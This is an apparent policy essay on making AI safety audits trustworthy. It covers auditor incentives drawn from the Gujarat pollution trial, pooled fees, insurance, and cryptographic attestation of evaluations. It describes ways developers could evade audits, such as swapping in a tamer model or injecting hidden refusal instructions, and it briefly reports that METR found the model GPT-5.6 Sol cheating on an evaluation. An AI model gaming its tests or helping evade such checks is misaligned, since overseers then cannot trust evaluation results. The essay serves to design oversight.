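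With random re-checks, an auditor would have to corrupt the verifier instead. An auditor facing a $3 million loss could offer a large bribe, and a single verifier would be an obvious target. An outside body could make bribery harder by drawing the verifier by lot from several organisations after the auditor submits its report.

A relying party could combine the two approaches by ordering a second audit for a random tenth of models, at about $40,000 per model overall, and re-checking the cases where the auditors disagree. It would also have to re-check some cases where they agree, because two auditors who both skipped the work would probably both write "safe".

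## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Re-checks and known-answer tests make skipping work riskier for an auditor, but the auditor may still depend on the developer for its next contract. A government could remove that dependence by choosing the auditor or controlling its pay. The best evidence that this can work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The trial in Gujarat

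In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to get an audit every year. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends its readings to the state regulator. Before the experiment began in 2009, the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the readings were unreliable.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories and auditors said an audit could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Factories that disclosed what they had paid gave an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

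The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, they assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants, the control group, kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

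Near the end of the second year, the researchers re-checked plants in both groups. In the control group, about 56% of the researchers' readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% as compliant, a gap of 29 percentage points. The reform reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

Some auditors appear to have made up their readings for smoke and dust. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Some of these plants were far over the limit, but others were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so these auditors most likely wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring. Under the reform, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of the re-check readings.

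The difference does not seem to be only a result of the reform attracting better auditors, because the same firms reported differently at reformed plants. Nine of the 42 audit firms working in the first year had clients in both groups, as did 15 of the 34 in the second. A given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants than at plants in the other group. That comparison uses only the auditors' reports. Measured against the re-checks, the same firms also seemed more accurate at reformed plants, but this estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

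The reformed plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the control group about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. These plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. When the regulator found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened in over 70% of cases to close the plant or cut off its power. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases.

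An earlier draft of the same study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), gave smaller figures for pollution but the same figures for false reporting.

| Result | 2012 draft | 2013 article |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of compliant readings in the control group | 29 points | 29 points |
| Reduction in that excess under the reform | 23 points | 23 points |
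| Fall in all pollutants (standard deviations) | 0.165 | 0.211 |
| Fall in water pollutants (standard deviations) | 0.223 | 0.300 |

The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate for all pollutants to 0.114. The researchers preferred not to cap the readings because those plants had a record of violations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

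### Which part of the package worked

Random assignment, central pay, higher fees and re-checks all began together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test the parts separately, and argue that the parts support one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent its readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, which would work against the re-checks. And if the fee for an assigned plant didn't cover the cost of the work, the auditor would have to cut corners or lose money.

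Accuracy pay started a year later, which gives a rough idea of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but jumped by 0.257 standard deviations, relative to the control group, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that auditors became more willing to report high readings, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed that year. The 2012 draft also contains a result that the published table leaves out. After adjustment for trends, the share of readings reported as compliant at the reformed plants rose by about 7 percentage points in the second year, the opposite of what accuracy pay should have caused. The draft attributes this to poor adjustment for the trend.

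Accuracy pay was probably too small to work on its own. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and taking measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, but the least accurate quarter of auditors received only 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate half. An auditor that cared only about that year's income could therefore have earned more by measuring nothing. Auditors may also have feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

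Tentative evidence suggests that re-checks by themselves made reporting more accurate. Auditors at control plants did not expect re-checks, but firms that had recently had a control plant re-checked then reported more accurately at control plants. The researchers think these firms realised that re-checks were possible there too.

The trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

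### What would carry over to AI

Accuracy pay would be the hardest part of the package to copy, because AI evaluations are harder to repeat than pollution readings. Suppose a model's true success rate on a set of dangerous tasks is 5%, and an honest auditor runs 100 tasks while the verifier runs 50. By chance alone, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. Bonuses based on such gaps would mostly reward luck. They would also penalize an auditor whose elicitation was better than the verifier's.

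The Gujarat formula averaged readings for nine pollutants and ranked dozens of audit firms. If only four auditors can test the strongest AI models, the least accurate quarter is a single firm, which may have ranked last by chance. It seems better to pay AI auditors for complete records and investigate any large gap in scores.

Noisy scores don't stop a government from using the other parts of the package: assigning auditors, funding them properly and inspecting a random sample of their work. But keeping auditors independent of their clients would be harder in AI, where there are so few of each. In Gujarat, an auditor could be strict with one factory and still have hundreds of other potential clients. Even under a lottery, an AI auditor may be assigned the same developer every year or two, which gives the two more opportunities to trade favours.

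Factories also knew in advance when the auditor would visit, so they could run their filters that day. Assigning auditors by lottery or paying them from a central fund doesn't solve this problem. The equivalent in AI is a developer giving the auditor a safer model than the one it releases.

### Assigning the auditor

If a regulator assigns auditors, a developer can't replace a strict one with a lenient one, and an auditor has much less to gain from being known as lenient. But the auditor can still save money by skipping the work, and the developer can still offer it a bribe or restrict its access to the model.

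Developers might also avoid a strict auditor by not taking part. The Gujarat audits were compulsory, and a factory that filed no report risked closure, but about 30% of the plants in the study filed none in a given year. The reform did not clearly change that share. If AI developers could decline an assigned auditor, those with something to hide would have a reason to do so.

The main drawback of assignment is a poor match between auditor and model. An expert in hacking can't replace an expert in virology, so the regulator would need a separate lottery for each subject, and some might have only one or two entrants. New auditors also have to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where auditors have much to learn about each client.

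A lottery also reduces the reward for good work, because a better reputation no longer brings more clients. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. A regulator could preserve part of this reward by giving auditors with good re-check results more lottery entries.

Developers may ask for the right to reject auditors, for example to protect trade secrets. If one of four qualified auditors is lenient, a random draw gives the developer a 25% chance of getting that one. If the developer can reject two of the others, the chance rises to 50%, and if it can reject all three, it is in effect choosing its own auditor. The regulator should therefore judge objections itself and publish how many it accepts.

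### Pooled fees and fixed fees

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the companies building the strongest models largely control who tests them, who pays and what the tester may publish. Pooled fees, where every developer pays into a fund that pays the auditors, would take away the companies' control over payment.

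Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays the rater matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

A fund that pays auditors achieves little if developers still choose them, because lenient auditors will still get more work. The fund also needs a compulsory levy, because in a market with few developers, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a large share of a voluntary budget. If six contributed equally, each could threaten to withdraw a sixth. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the audits themselves, so their trial did not test how well a regulator would collect it.

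The sum need not be large. If an audit costs $400,000 and random re-checks add $27,000, as in the earlier example, 20 audits a year would cost about $8.5 million. The main difficulty is political, since someone has to decide which models need an audit and how much to spend on each, and developers will lobby over both decisions.

A simpler reform is to fix the fee and make the developer pay it in advance. The developer then can't withhold payment after a bad report, and auditors can't win contracts by offering a price too low for the work. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies that required payment upfront. In a theoretical model by Bolton and co-authors, cited in the 2012 draft, agencies are especially likely to inflate ratings if clients pay part of the fee afterwards.

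An auditor paid in advance can still hope for the next contract, and a fixed fee still rewards it for doing less. The right fee is also hard to choose. In Gujarat the researchers could work from the regulator's price list for collecting and analysing samples. AI evaluations have no such list, and their cost depends heavily on how much computing power the auditor uses. If the fee is too low, good auditors will stay away or cut corners. One solution is to pay a fixed fee for staff time and reimburse computing costs against receipts. An auditor that ran no tests would then have no receipts to submit, although it could still waste computing power on meaningless runs.

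### Rotation and bans on other work

Rotation forces a company to change its auditor every few years. This limits how much an auditor can earn by pleasing one client, and it brings in a successor who may notice that the previous auditor's work is missing. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of compulsory rotation when the US Congress was considering corporate auditing reforms in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

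When the trial began, Gujarat already had a rotation rule that limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, but false reporting was still widespread. The trial did not test rotation, and reporting might have been even worse without it. But the rule let plants choose their next auditor, so a firm known for leniency could expect a steady supply of new clients.

The main drawback of rotating auditors is that each new one has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. A small field also soon runs out of new auditors. With four qualified auditors and three-year terms, each would return after nine years. If only two can do the work, they swap clients every three years, and each has a reason not to expose the other's shortcuts.

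Auditors can also earn money by selling other services to the companies they audit. Enron, for example, paid Arthur Andersen consulting fees. American law now restricts the other services that auditors and credit-rating agencies can sell to the companies they assess. A ban on such services prevents a client from rewarding a lenient auditor with a consulting contract, but it doesn't address the audit fee itself or an auditor's employee who hopes for a job with the developer.

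A ban can also drive good auditors away. According to the 2012 draft, many of the best-regarded audit firms in Gujarat had already cut back or closed their audit business to focus on environmental consulting. An AI evaluator that earns more from research contracts than from audits might make the same choice. A ban that covered only sales to developers the evaluator is auditing, or has audited in the past year or two, would drive away fewer evaluators than a general ban.

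### What the pay should depend on

An auditor that a regulator has assigned and paid in advance still needs an incentive to do the work. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled how a government could provide that incentive if it can't tell careful auditors from careless ones. In the model, a careful auditor spends one unit more than a careless one and detects unsafe conduct 60% of the time, while a careless auditor detects nothing. AI companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to work safely or save time by taking risks.

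Paying every auditor the same amount would not help, because careless auditors would still be one unit better off. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches would not help either if the threat of a careful auditor is enough to make companies behave safely. The government would pay only for results, but a careful auditor would have nobody to catch. It would earn no bounty, just like a careless auditor, and would also lose the unit it spent on being careful. A larger bounty would not change this, so auditors would learn to be careless and companies would go on taking risks.

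Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor unless evidence emerges that it missed unsafe conduct. They set the payment at 1.2 units. A careful auditor's clients behave safely, so it keeps the payment and makes a profit of 0.2 units, while a careless auditor loses the payment because its clients take risks that it fails to catch.

| Auditor | What companies do | Auditor's profit with a bounty | Auditor's profit if paid unless it missed something |
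|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Work safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Careless | Take risks | 0 | 0 |

The table covers AI systems that are dangerous enough for society to want caution but tempting enough for companies to rush. Bova et al. simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers. In the long run, no auditors became careful with bounties, but many, though not all, did with the recommended payment. If companies come to work safely whatever the auditor does, a careless auditor has no unsafe work to miss and keeps its payment. Auditors then become careless again, and some companies return to taking risks.

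Mixing the two kinds of payment eliminated the benefit when bounties made up 20% of the money. Bova et al. also warn that bounties could tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate dangers.

The model is generous to the recommended payment because it assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor misses unsafe conduct. Suppose instead that it finds out only a fraction m of the time. A careless auditor then keeps the payment g with probability 1 − m, and careful work pays only if

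g − c > (1 − m)g, or g > c/m,

where c is the extra cost of careful work. If c is $400,000 and the government discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to exceed $4 million per audit. For disasters that may never happen, m could be far lower. Re-checks would raise m because they can expose missing work before anyone gets hurt.

Known-answer tests could also make the bounty work. The bounty fails because careful auditors run out of unsafe conduct to find, but a verifier can keep planting flaws for them to find even when every real company behaves well.

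Some of the model's other assumptions fit AI poorly. When Bova et al. cut the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, the recommended payment did less to reduce risk. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out both direct competition between auditors and collusion between auditors and companies. It also assumes that companies obey a rule requiring them to hire an auditor.

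The threat of losing the payment could discourage careful auditors from joining. If companies take risks even when they face a careful auditor, the auditor must catch both competing companies to keep its payment. With a 60% chance of catching each, it keeps the payment only 36% of the time and loses about 0.57 units on average. A fairer rule would take the payment back only if the auditor had failed to do the promised work, but the government would then have to inspect that work.

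### Public auditors

A government can avoid private fees by employing the auditors itself. Salaried civil servants have no contract with a developer to renew and no reason to compete on price. Britain's AISI already tests models this way, although it usually needs the developer's cooperation to get access before release.

Public auditors can also be tempted to skip work, since they get the same salary either way. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Public auditors may also face pressure from ministers who want a national company to succeed, or may hope to work for a developer later. Their audits need re-checking too, preferably by a body that reports to someone else.

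Bova et al. compared private auditors with a government that inspects companies itself and detects unsafe conduct just as well. Where society wants caution, the government did better, and every company worked safely. But it slowed companies down when the risks were low enough that society would have preferred speed. Private auditors mostly stopped investing in careful work in those cases because it was no longer profitable. The comparison assumes that government inspectors always do careful work, which is in doubt.

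The main difficulty with a public auditor is recruitment. A public body would have to compete with developers for the few people who can test the strongest models, and it might struggle to match what developers pay. A government would need far fewer staff if it used them for re-checks and left most full audits to private firms.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as an alternative to letting them choose and pay their own certifiers. The insurer would assess the risk before agreeing to cover it. If it relied on a superficial audit, it could charge too little for dangerous models and would have to pay when something went wrong, so it would have a financial reason to choose a careful auditor and check the work.

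LawAI, a research organisation, makes a related argument using the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood saves money on every house that doesn't burn, so it has more reason to pay for prevention.

But an insurer only cares about losses up to the limit of its policy. In the earlier invented example, careful auditing costs $400,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If the policy pays out $1 billion, a careful audit saves the insurer $5 million a year on average, so the insurer will pay for one. If the policy pays out only $50 million, the audit saves $250,000, which is less than it costs, so the insurer would skip it even if the disaster could do $100 billion of damage. With these figures, the policy has to cover at least $80 million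 for careful auditing to be worthwhile to the insurer.

Insurers may also be unable to tell whether a client has the safety controls it claims to have, a problem raised in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers in that market never developed a reliable way to verify such controls. Requiring insurance could therefore raise premiums without improving audits.

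The main cost is the premium, which could be very high because nobody knows how to price the risk, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Developers could instead insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, which could lead them to set up a mutual insurance fund, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Each developer would then stand to lose money if a competitor's audit was superficial, and developers have the skills to recognize such an audit. But they would have to show their rivals how their models work, and they might all prefer lenient audits if they expected the government to pay for the worst disasters.

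Catastrophe bonds offer another source of money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral. The developer pays them a regular return, and they can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Because the money is there from the start, payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent after a disaster. But each investor may hold only a small share of a bond and have little reason to pay for an audit alone. If they all rely on a report that the developer commissioned, the developer is again choosing and paying the auditor.

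## Technical proof that an evaluation was run

An auditor that a regulator has chosen and paid can still skip the tests, so a verifier needs evidence that they were run. Much of this evidence requires no new technology, because running the tests leaves ordinary records. Some of these records are much harder to fake than others.

### Plans, transcripts and hashes

Before testing, the auditor can create the first record by writing down which questions it will ask, how many times, with what tools and token limits, and how it will score the answers. It gives this plan to the verifier so that the auditor can't later drop a test or quietly cut ten attempts to one. During the test, the auditor keeps the exact identifier of the model version, a full transcript of every attempt, the scoring code, and receipts or server logs for the computing power used.

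The auditor then publishes a hash of these records, the same kind of digital fingerprint that Navaie proposes for research files. The hash doesn't reveal the records' contents, but any later change to them would produce a different hash. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a published hash can establish that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time and has not changed since. But an auditor could invent 3,000 answers before publishing their hash, and the hash would still match.

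| Record | What it can expose | What the auditor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan fixed in advance | Dropped tests, fewer attempts, a scoring rule changed afterwards | Invent results that fit the plan |
| Model identifier | A test of the wrong version | Copy the right identifier onto the report |
| Full transcripts | Missing attempts, scores with no answers behind them | Write fake transcripts or relabel the developer's |
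| Scoring code | A score that the transcripts don't support | Score fake transcripts correctly |
| Compute records | No test, or a much smaller one | Pay for meaningless runs |
| Published hash | Transcripts altered or added after the announcement of a re-check | Publish the hash of a false record |

An auditor with a fixed plan can still run a test five times and keep only the result it likes. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that claim scientific discoveries, proposes that an independent authority register records before a run begins. If an auditor then started a run and discarded it, there would be a gap in the records.

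The reliability of records also depends on who holds them. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the storage could still change an entry and recompute the whole chain, unless an outside service holds a copy of the latest hash. Some evaluation software lacks even this protection. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which presents a common format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its current release produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could edit.

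Fake transcripts are harder to produce if the developer has to sign them too. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a system for inspecting private files, the two sides each keep a running hash of their exchange and sign it as they go. In an AI evaluation, the auditor and the developer could do the same for every prompt and answer. The auditor could then invent answers only with the developer's help, which would hinder an auditor who wants to save money but not one whose client wants a certificate without a real evaluation.

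To catch an auditor reusing old work under a new date, as BF Borgers did, the verifier could also issue a random code on the day testing starts and require it in every session. Old transcripts would lack the code, and if the auditor pasted it in, the transcripts would no longer match the developer's signed copy.

### What a report should disclose

Records are of little use if the report is too vague to check against them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of disclosures. Auditors would report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the client selected and paid them, and who reviewed the result. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limitations of their work.

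Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the auditors had tested (1.25). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on selection, pay and conflicts of interest (0.15). Only three reports gave any information on this last point, mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison. No report stated what change to the model would make its results out of date.

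Staufer and colleagues examined 21 rules and company policies and found that only two required or recommended disclosing the auditor's access and resources.

These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report could earn a 2 for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor's disclosures are hard to verify, and point out that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits to deal with fraud.

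An audit card therefore does not prove that the work took place, but it makes a lie more specific. The statement "We made 3,000 attempts on this version between 3 and 14 May, with a limit of 2 million tokens each" contains several details that could be checked against server logs, and if it were false, a court would find it easier to call it fraud.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip can also produce an attestation, which is a statement of which software the enclave loaded, signed with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.

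Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model without requiring the developer and the auditor to trust each other:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. An enclave starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. It publishes an attestation linking the key to that software.
3. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its model with the key and loads it into the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions. Neither side sees what the other has loaded.
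4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the model, a hash of the test program and questions, and the result. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. A user later sends a prompt to a model in another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. The user receives the answer with an attestation that links it to the model, the prompt and the audit result.

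An auditor in this scheme can't invent a score after the fact, because it can't get the chip to sign one. But it could load a program that asks 30 questions instead of 300, or one that just prints "5%", and the signature would be valid either way. Outsiders see only the program's hash, so someone has to read the program in the first step.

Releasing only a single overall result keeps the questions secret but also prevents anyone from reading the transcripts. METR had to look at what GPT-5.6 Sol did before it could report how the model had cheated. An enclave could instead encrypt the transcripts so that only the verifier could open them.

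The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The three tests, XSum (summarising news articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and ToxicChat (prompts that may provoke offensive answers), used 500 prompts each. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed it by storing its numbers less precisely. In an optional step before the audit, an enclave can do this compression and sign a statement linking the compressed version to the original.

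| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip (GPU), uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU, without the enclave. At the enclave's speed, a model would need more than 12 days to write 2 million tokens, the lower limit in AISI's example of a hacking test. Such hardware is feasible for short multiple-choice tests but not for long tasks.

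Most of this slowdown comes from using ordinary processors, and newer GPUs have their own protected modes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown on Nvidia's hardware at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described this protection as limited to a single GPU, which is too small for the strongest models. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs. The slowdown therefore seems a weaker objection than it was in 2025.

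Everyone still has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype is Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, such as observing side effects of the computation. The attestation identifies the software in use, so users can reject versions with known weaknesses. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware. Anyone relying on the audit could then choose which company's attestation to trust, but this would increase the developer's risk of theft, because breaking any one enclave could leak the model.

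### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusting a chip maker. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains. For example, it could show that a secret model gives a certain answer to a certain question.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then runs the test questions as usual and saves the answers. For each answer, software produces a proof that a model with that hash gives that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score without seeing the weights. An auditor acting alone could not fake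 such a proof, because making one requires the weights.

The proofs can come hours after the answers, so they don't have to slow down the test. South and colleagues call this approach "predict, then prove". A customer can also challenge the developer later to prove that a particular answer came from the audited model. The demonstrations used small models. The most capable was nanoGPT, a simple program modelled on OpenAI's early GPT-2, and each token of its output needed a separate proof.

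Larger models are the main difficulty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original computation. It cites a system that needs around 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model of up to 13 billion parameters. If each answer needed one such proof, the 3,000 answers in the earlier invented audit would take about 31 days on one machine.

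These proofs are coming to require less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for certifying the outcome of training, takes 138 seconds to register the weights of a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama model, 53 seconds to produce a proof, and less than half a second to check it. That proof covers one pass through the model, and the speed tests used artificial inputs. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by layer so that many machines can share it. But in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci still judged such proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

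### Checking a sample of the computation

The developer can avoid most of this computation if it has to prove only a random part of the evaluation. Anchuri and colleagues sample within a single answer, which a language model computes through many layers of simple calculations. The developer first commits to all the intermediate values by publishing a hash of them. The verifier then picks a random value in the last layer, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, picks one of those and repeats the check, working back to the input.

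The method checks a whole path of values through the model because checking isolated values often misses a substitution. Discrepancies between different models appeared mostly in the later layers. Sampling cuts the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of forging the values failed. The guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof, though, and mainly covers substituting a model that behaves very differently from the promised one. The basic version also reveals some of the model's internal values to the verifier.

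*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples whole answers instead. The system is for customers who suspect that an AI company is charging for one model and running a cheaper one. The company publishes a hash of the model it claims to use. With each answer, it commits to the scores the model gave possible next tokens. An inspector sends requests that look like any customer's, then reveals itself and demands proof for those answers.

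The same model can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the inspector can't require an exact match. Instead, the company recomputes the answer with a more precise version of the model, forcing it to choose the same tokens, and proves how far the two sets of scores differ at each step. Honest runs differ very little, so the inspector flags the answer if too many steps show a large gap.

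Guo and colleagues tested four open models on questions from three sets covering mathematics and general knowledge. The table gives the chance of flagging a single dishonest answer.

| What the company did | Chance of flagging one answer |
|---|---|
| Ran a much smaller model from the same family | 42% to 99% |
| Ran the right model with less precise numbers | 1.3% to 10.3% |

No honest answer among the thousands tested raised a flag. Guo and colleagues used the pattern of small differences to estimate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. Keeping the necessary records slowed the service by 1% or less, but producing each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. The prototype still relied on trusted hardware because it produced its proofs inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. The method could use mathematical proofs instead.

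Even if each check is unlikely to detect cheating, checking can work for a service that handles many requests. Suppose a company cheats on 10% of requests and a check exposes a dishonest answer only 1% of the time. After 3,000 checks, the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching the company at least once. For a company that answers billions of requests a day, 3,000 proofs add almost no work.

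If a developer gave the auditor a much smaller model for all 3,000 answers in a safety evaluation, proofs for ten random answers would expose the substitution more than 99% of the time, even at the lowest detection rate of 42% per proof. But generating those ten proofs could take longer than generating all 3,000 answers. The experiments also didn't test the substitution that matters most for safety, a tamer variant of the same size. If that were as hard to detect as the change in precision, the verifier might need about 230 proofs for a 95% chance of catching it.

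IMMACULATE also depends on the company not recognising the inspector, but before a release the developer knows who is testing its model. It could register the tamer model's hash from the start, and every proof would then be valid.

### An answer to a different question

A developer can also cheat by running the right model on the wrong input. For example, an auditor might submit a loan application to a bank's model, and the bank might return the model's genuine decision on a different applicant. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof would expose this, because either can link each output to its exact input.

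In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied what an auditor can do without such a link. They trained 1,500 small classifiers that sort cases into two groups based on five numbers. For each query, they produced an honest response and a manipulated one. To make the manipulated response look plausible, they took it from the most similar case that the classifier placed in the opposite group with about the same confidence.

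They then trained a second neural network, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of response apart, and tested it on classifiers it had not seen. They scored it by how often it rated a manipulated response more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50.

The probe's score depended most on its level of access to the classifier. A probe given only the classifier's decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the classifier's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. With all of this access, the average score was still only about 0.69.

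More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, especially for probes with more access. More compute, meaning a larger probe, rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes. When Goyal and colleagues instead used probes to estimate how unequally a classifier treated two groups, data and compute mattered more than access, because the answer depends on averages of the outputs. An auditor should therefore decide what it is looking for before negotiating access.

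Detection would probably be harder in practice than in the experiment. The probes learned from many labelled examples of one kind of manipulation, which few real auditors would have. The manipulated responses also included the classifier's true internal activity for the substituted case. A more determined developer might fake the internal activity to match, though Goyal and colleagues expect faking several layers to be harder than faking a decision.

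Language models also differ from these classifiers because their replies usually show which question they are answering. The nearest equivalent might be a developer that secretly adds "refuse anything about biology" to each of the auditor's prompts. An attestation can expose this only if it covers the full text that reached the model, including any added instructions.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

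Attestation shows that a stated computation took place on a given model, but not that the test was worth running, that elicitation was adequate, or that the public is using the same model. Bicakci, who proposes attestation for AI systems that help score research grant applications, likewise says that it can show that the funding agency used the declared model and scoring rules on an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

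In AISI's example, a higher token limit might have raised the score from 5% to 30%. An auditor could still run the test with the lower limit in an enclave and publish a valid attestation of the 5% score. Readers may trust that score more than they should because of the cryptography attached to it. The test plan should therefore state the token limit and the reasons for it, and someone with relevant expertise should judge the plan before the run.

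Deployment needs its own attestation. The last step of Attestable Audits provides one, but only for users whose prompts go to an enclave. A developer could serve the audited model to those users and a different model to everyone else.

A hash of the weights also leaves out much of the product. A developer could switch off the filters that block dangerous answers without changing the weights. The attestation would have to cover those filters, the developer's standing instructions and any tools the model can use.

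A change to any of these parts, even a spelling correction in the instructions, would change the hash. A developer that updates its product every week would need either a new audit each time or a rule for deciding which changes are too small to matter. Someone other than the developer would have to apply that rule, because otherwise the developer could present a major change as a minor one and keep the old certificate.

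## When the auditor is an AI system

An evaluation can produce more text than auditors have time to read. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 3,000 answers in the invented audit described earlier would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. SecureBio had less than three weeks between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Language models can read thousands of answers at once and for much less money, so auditors have good reasons to let them run tests, score answers and search logs.

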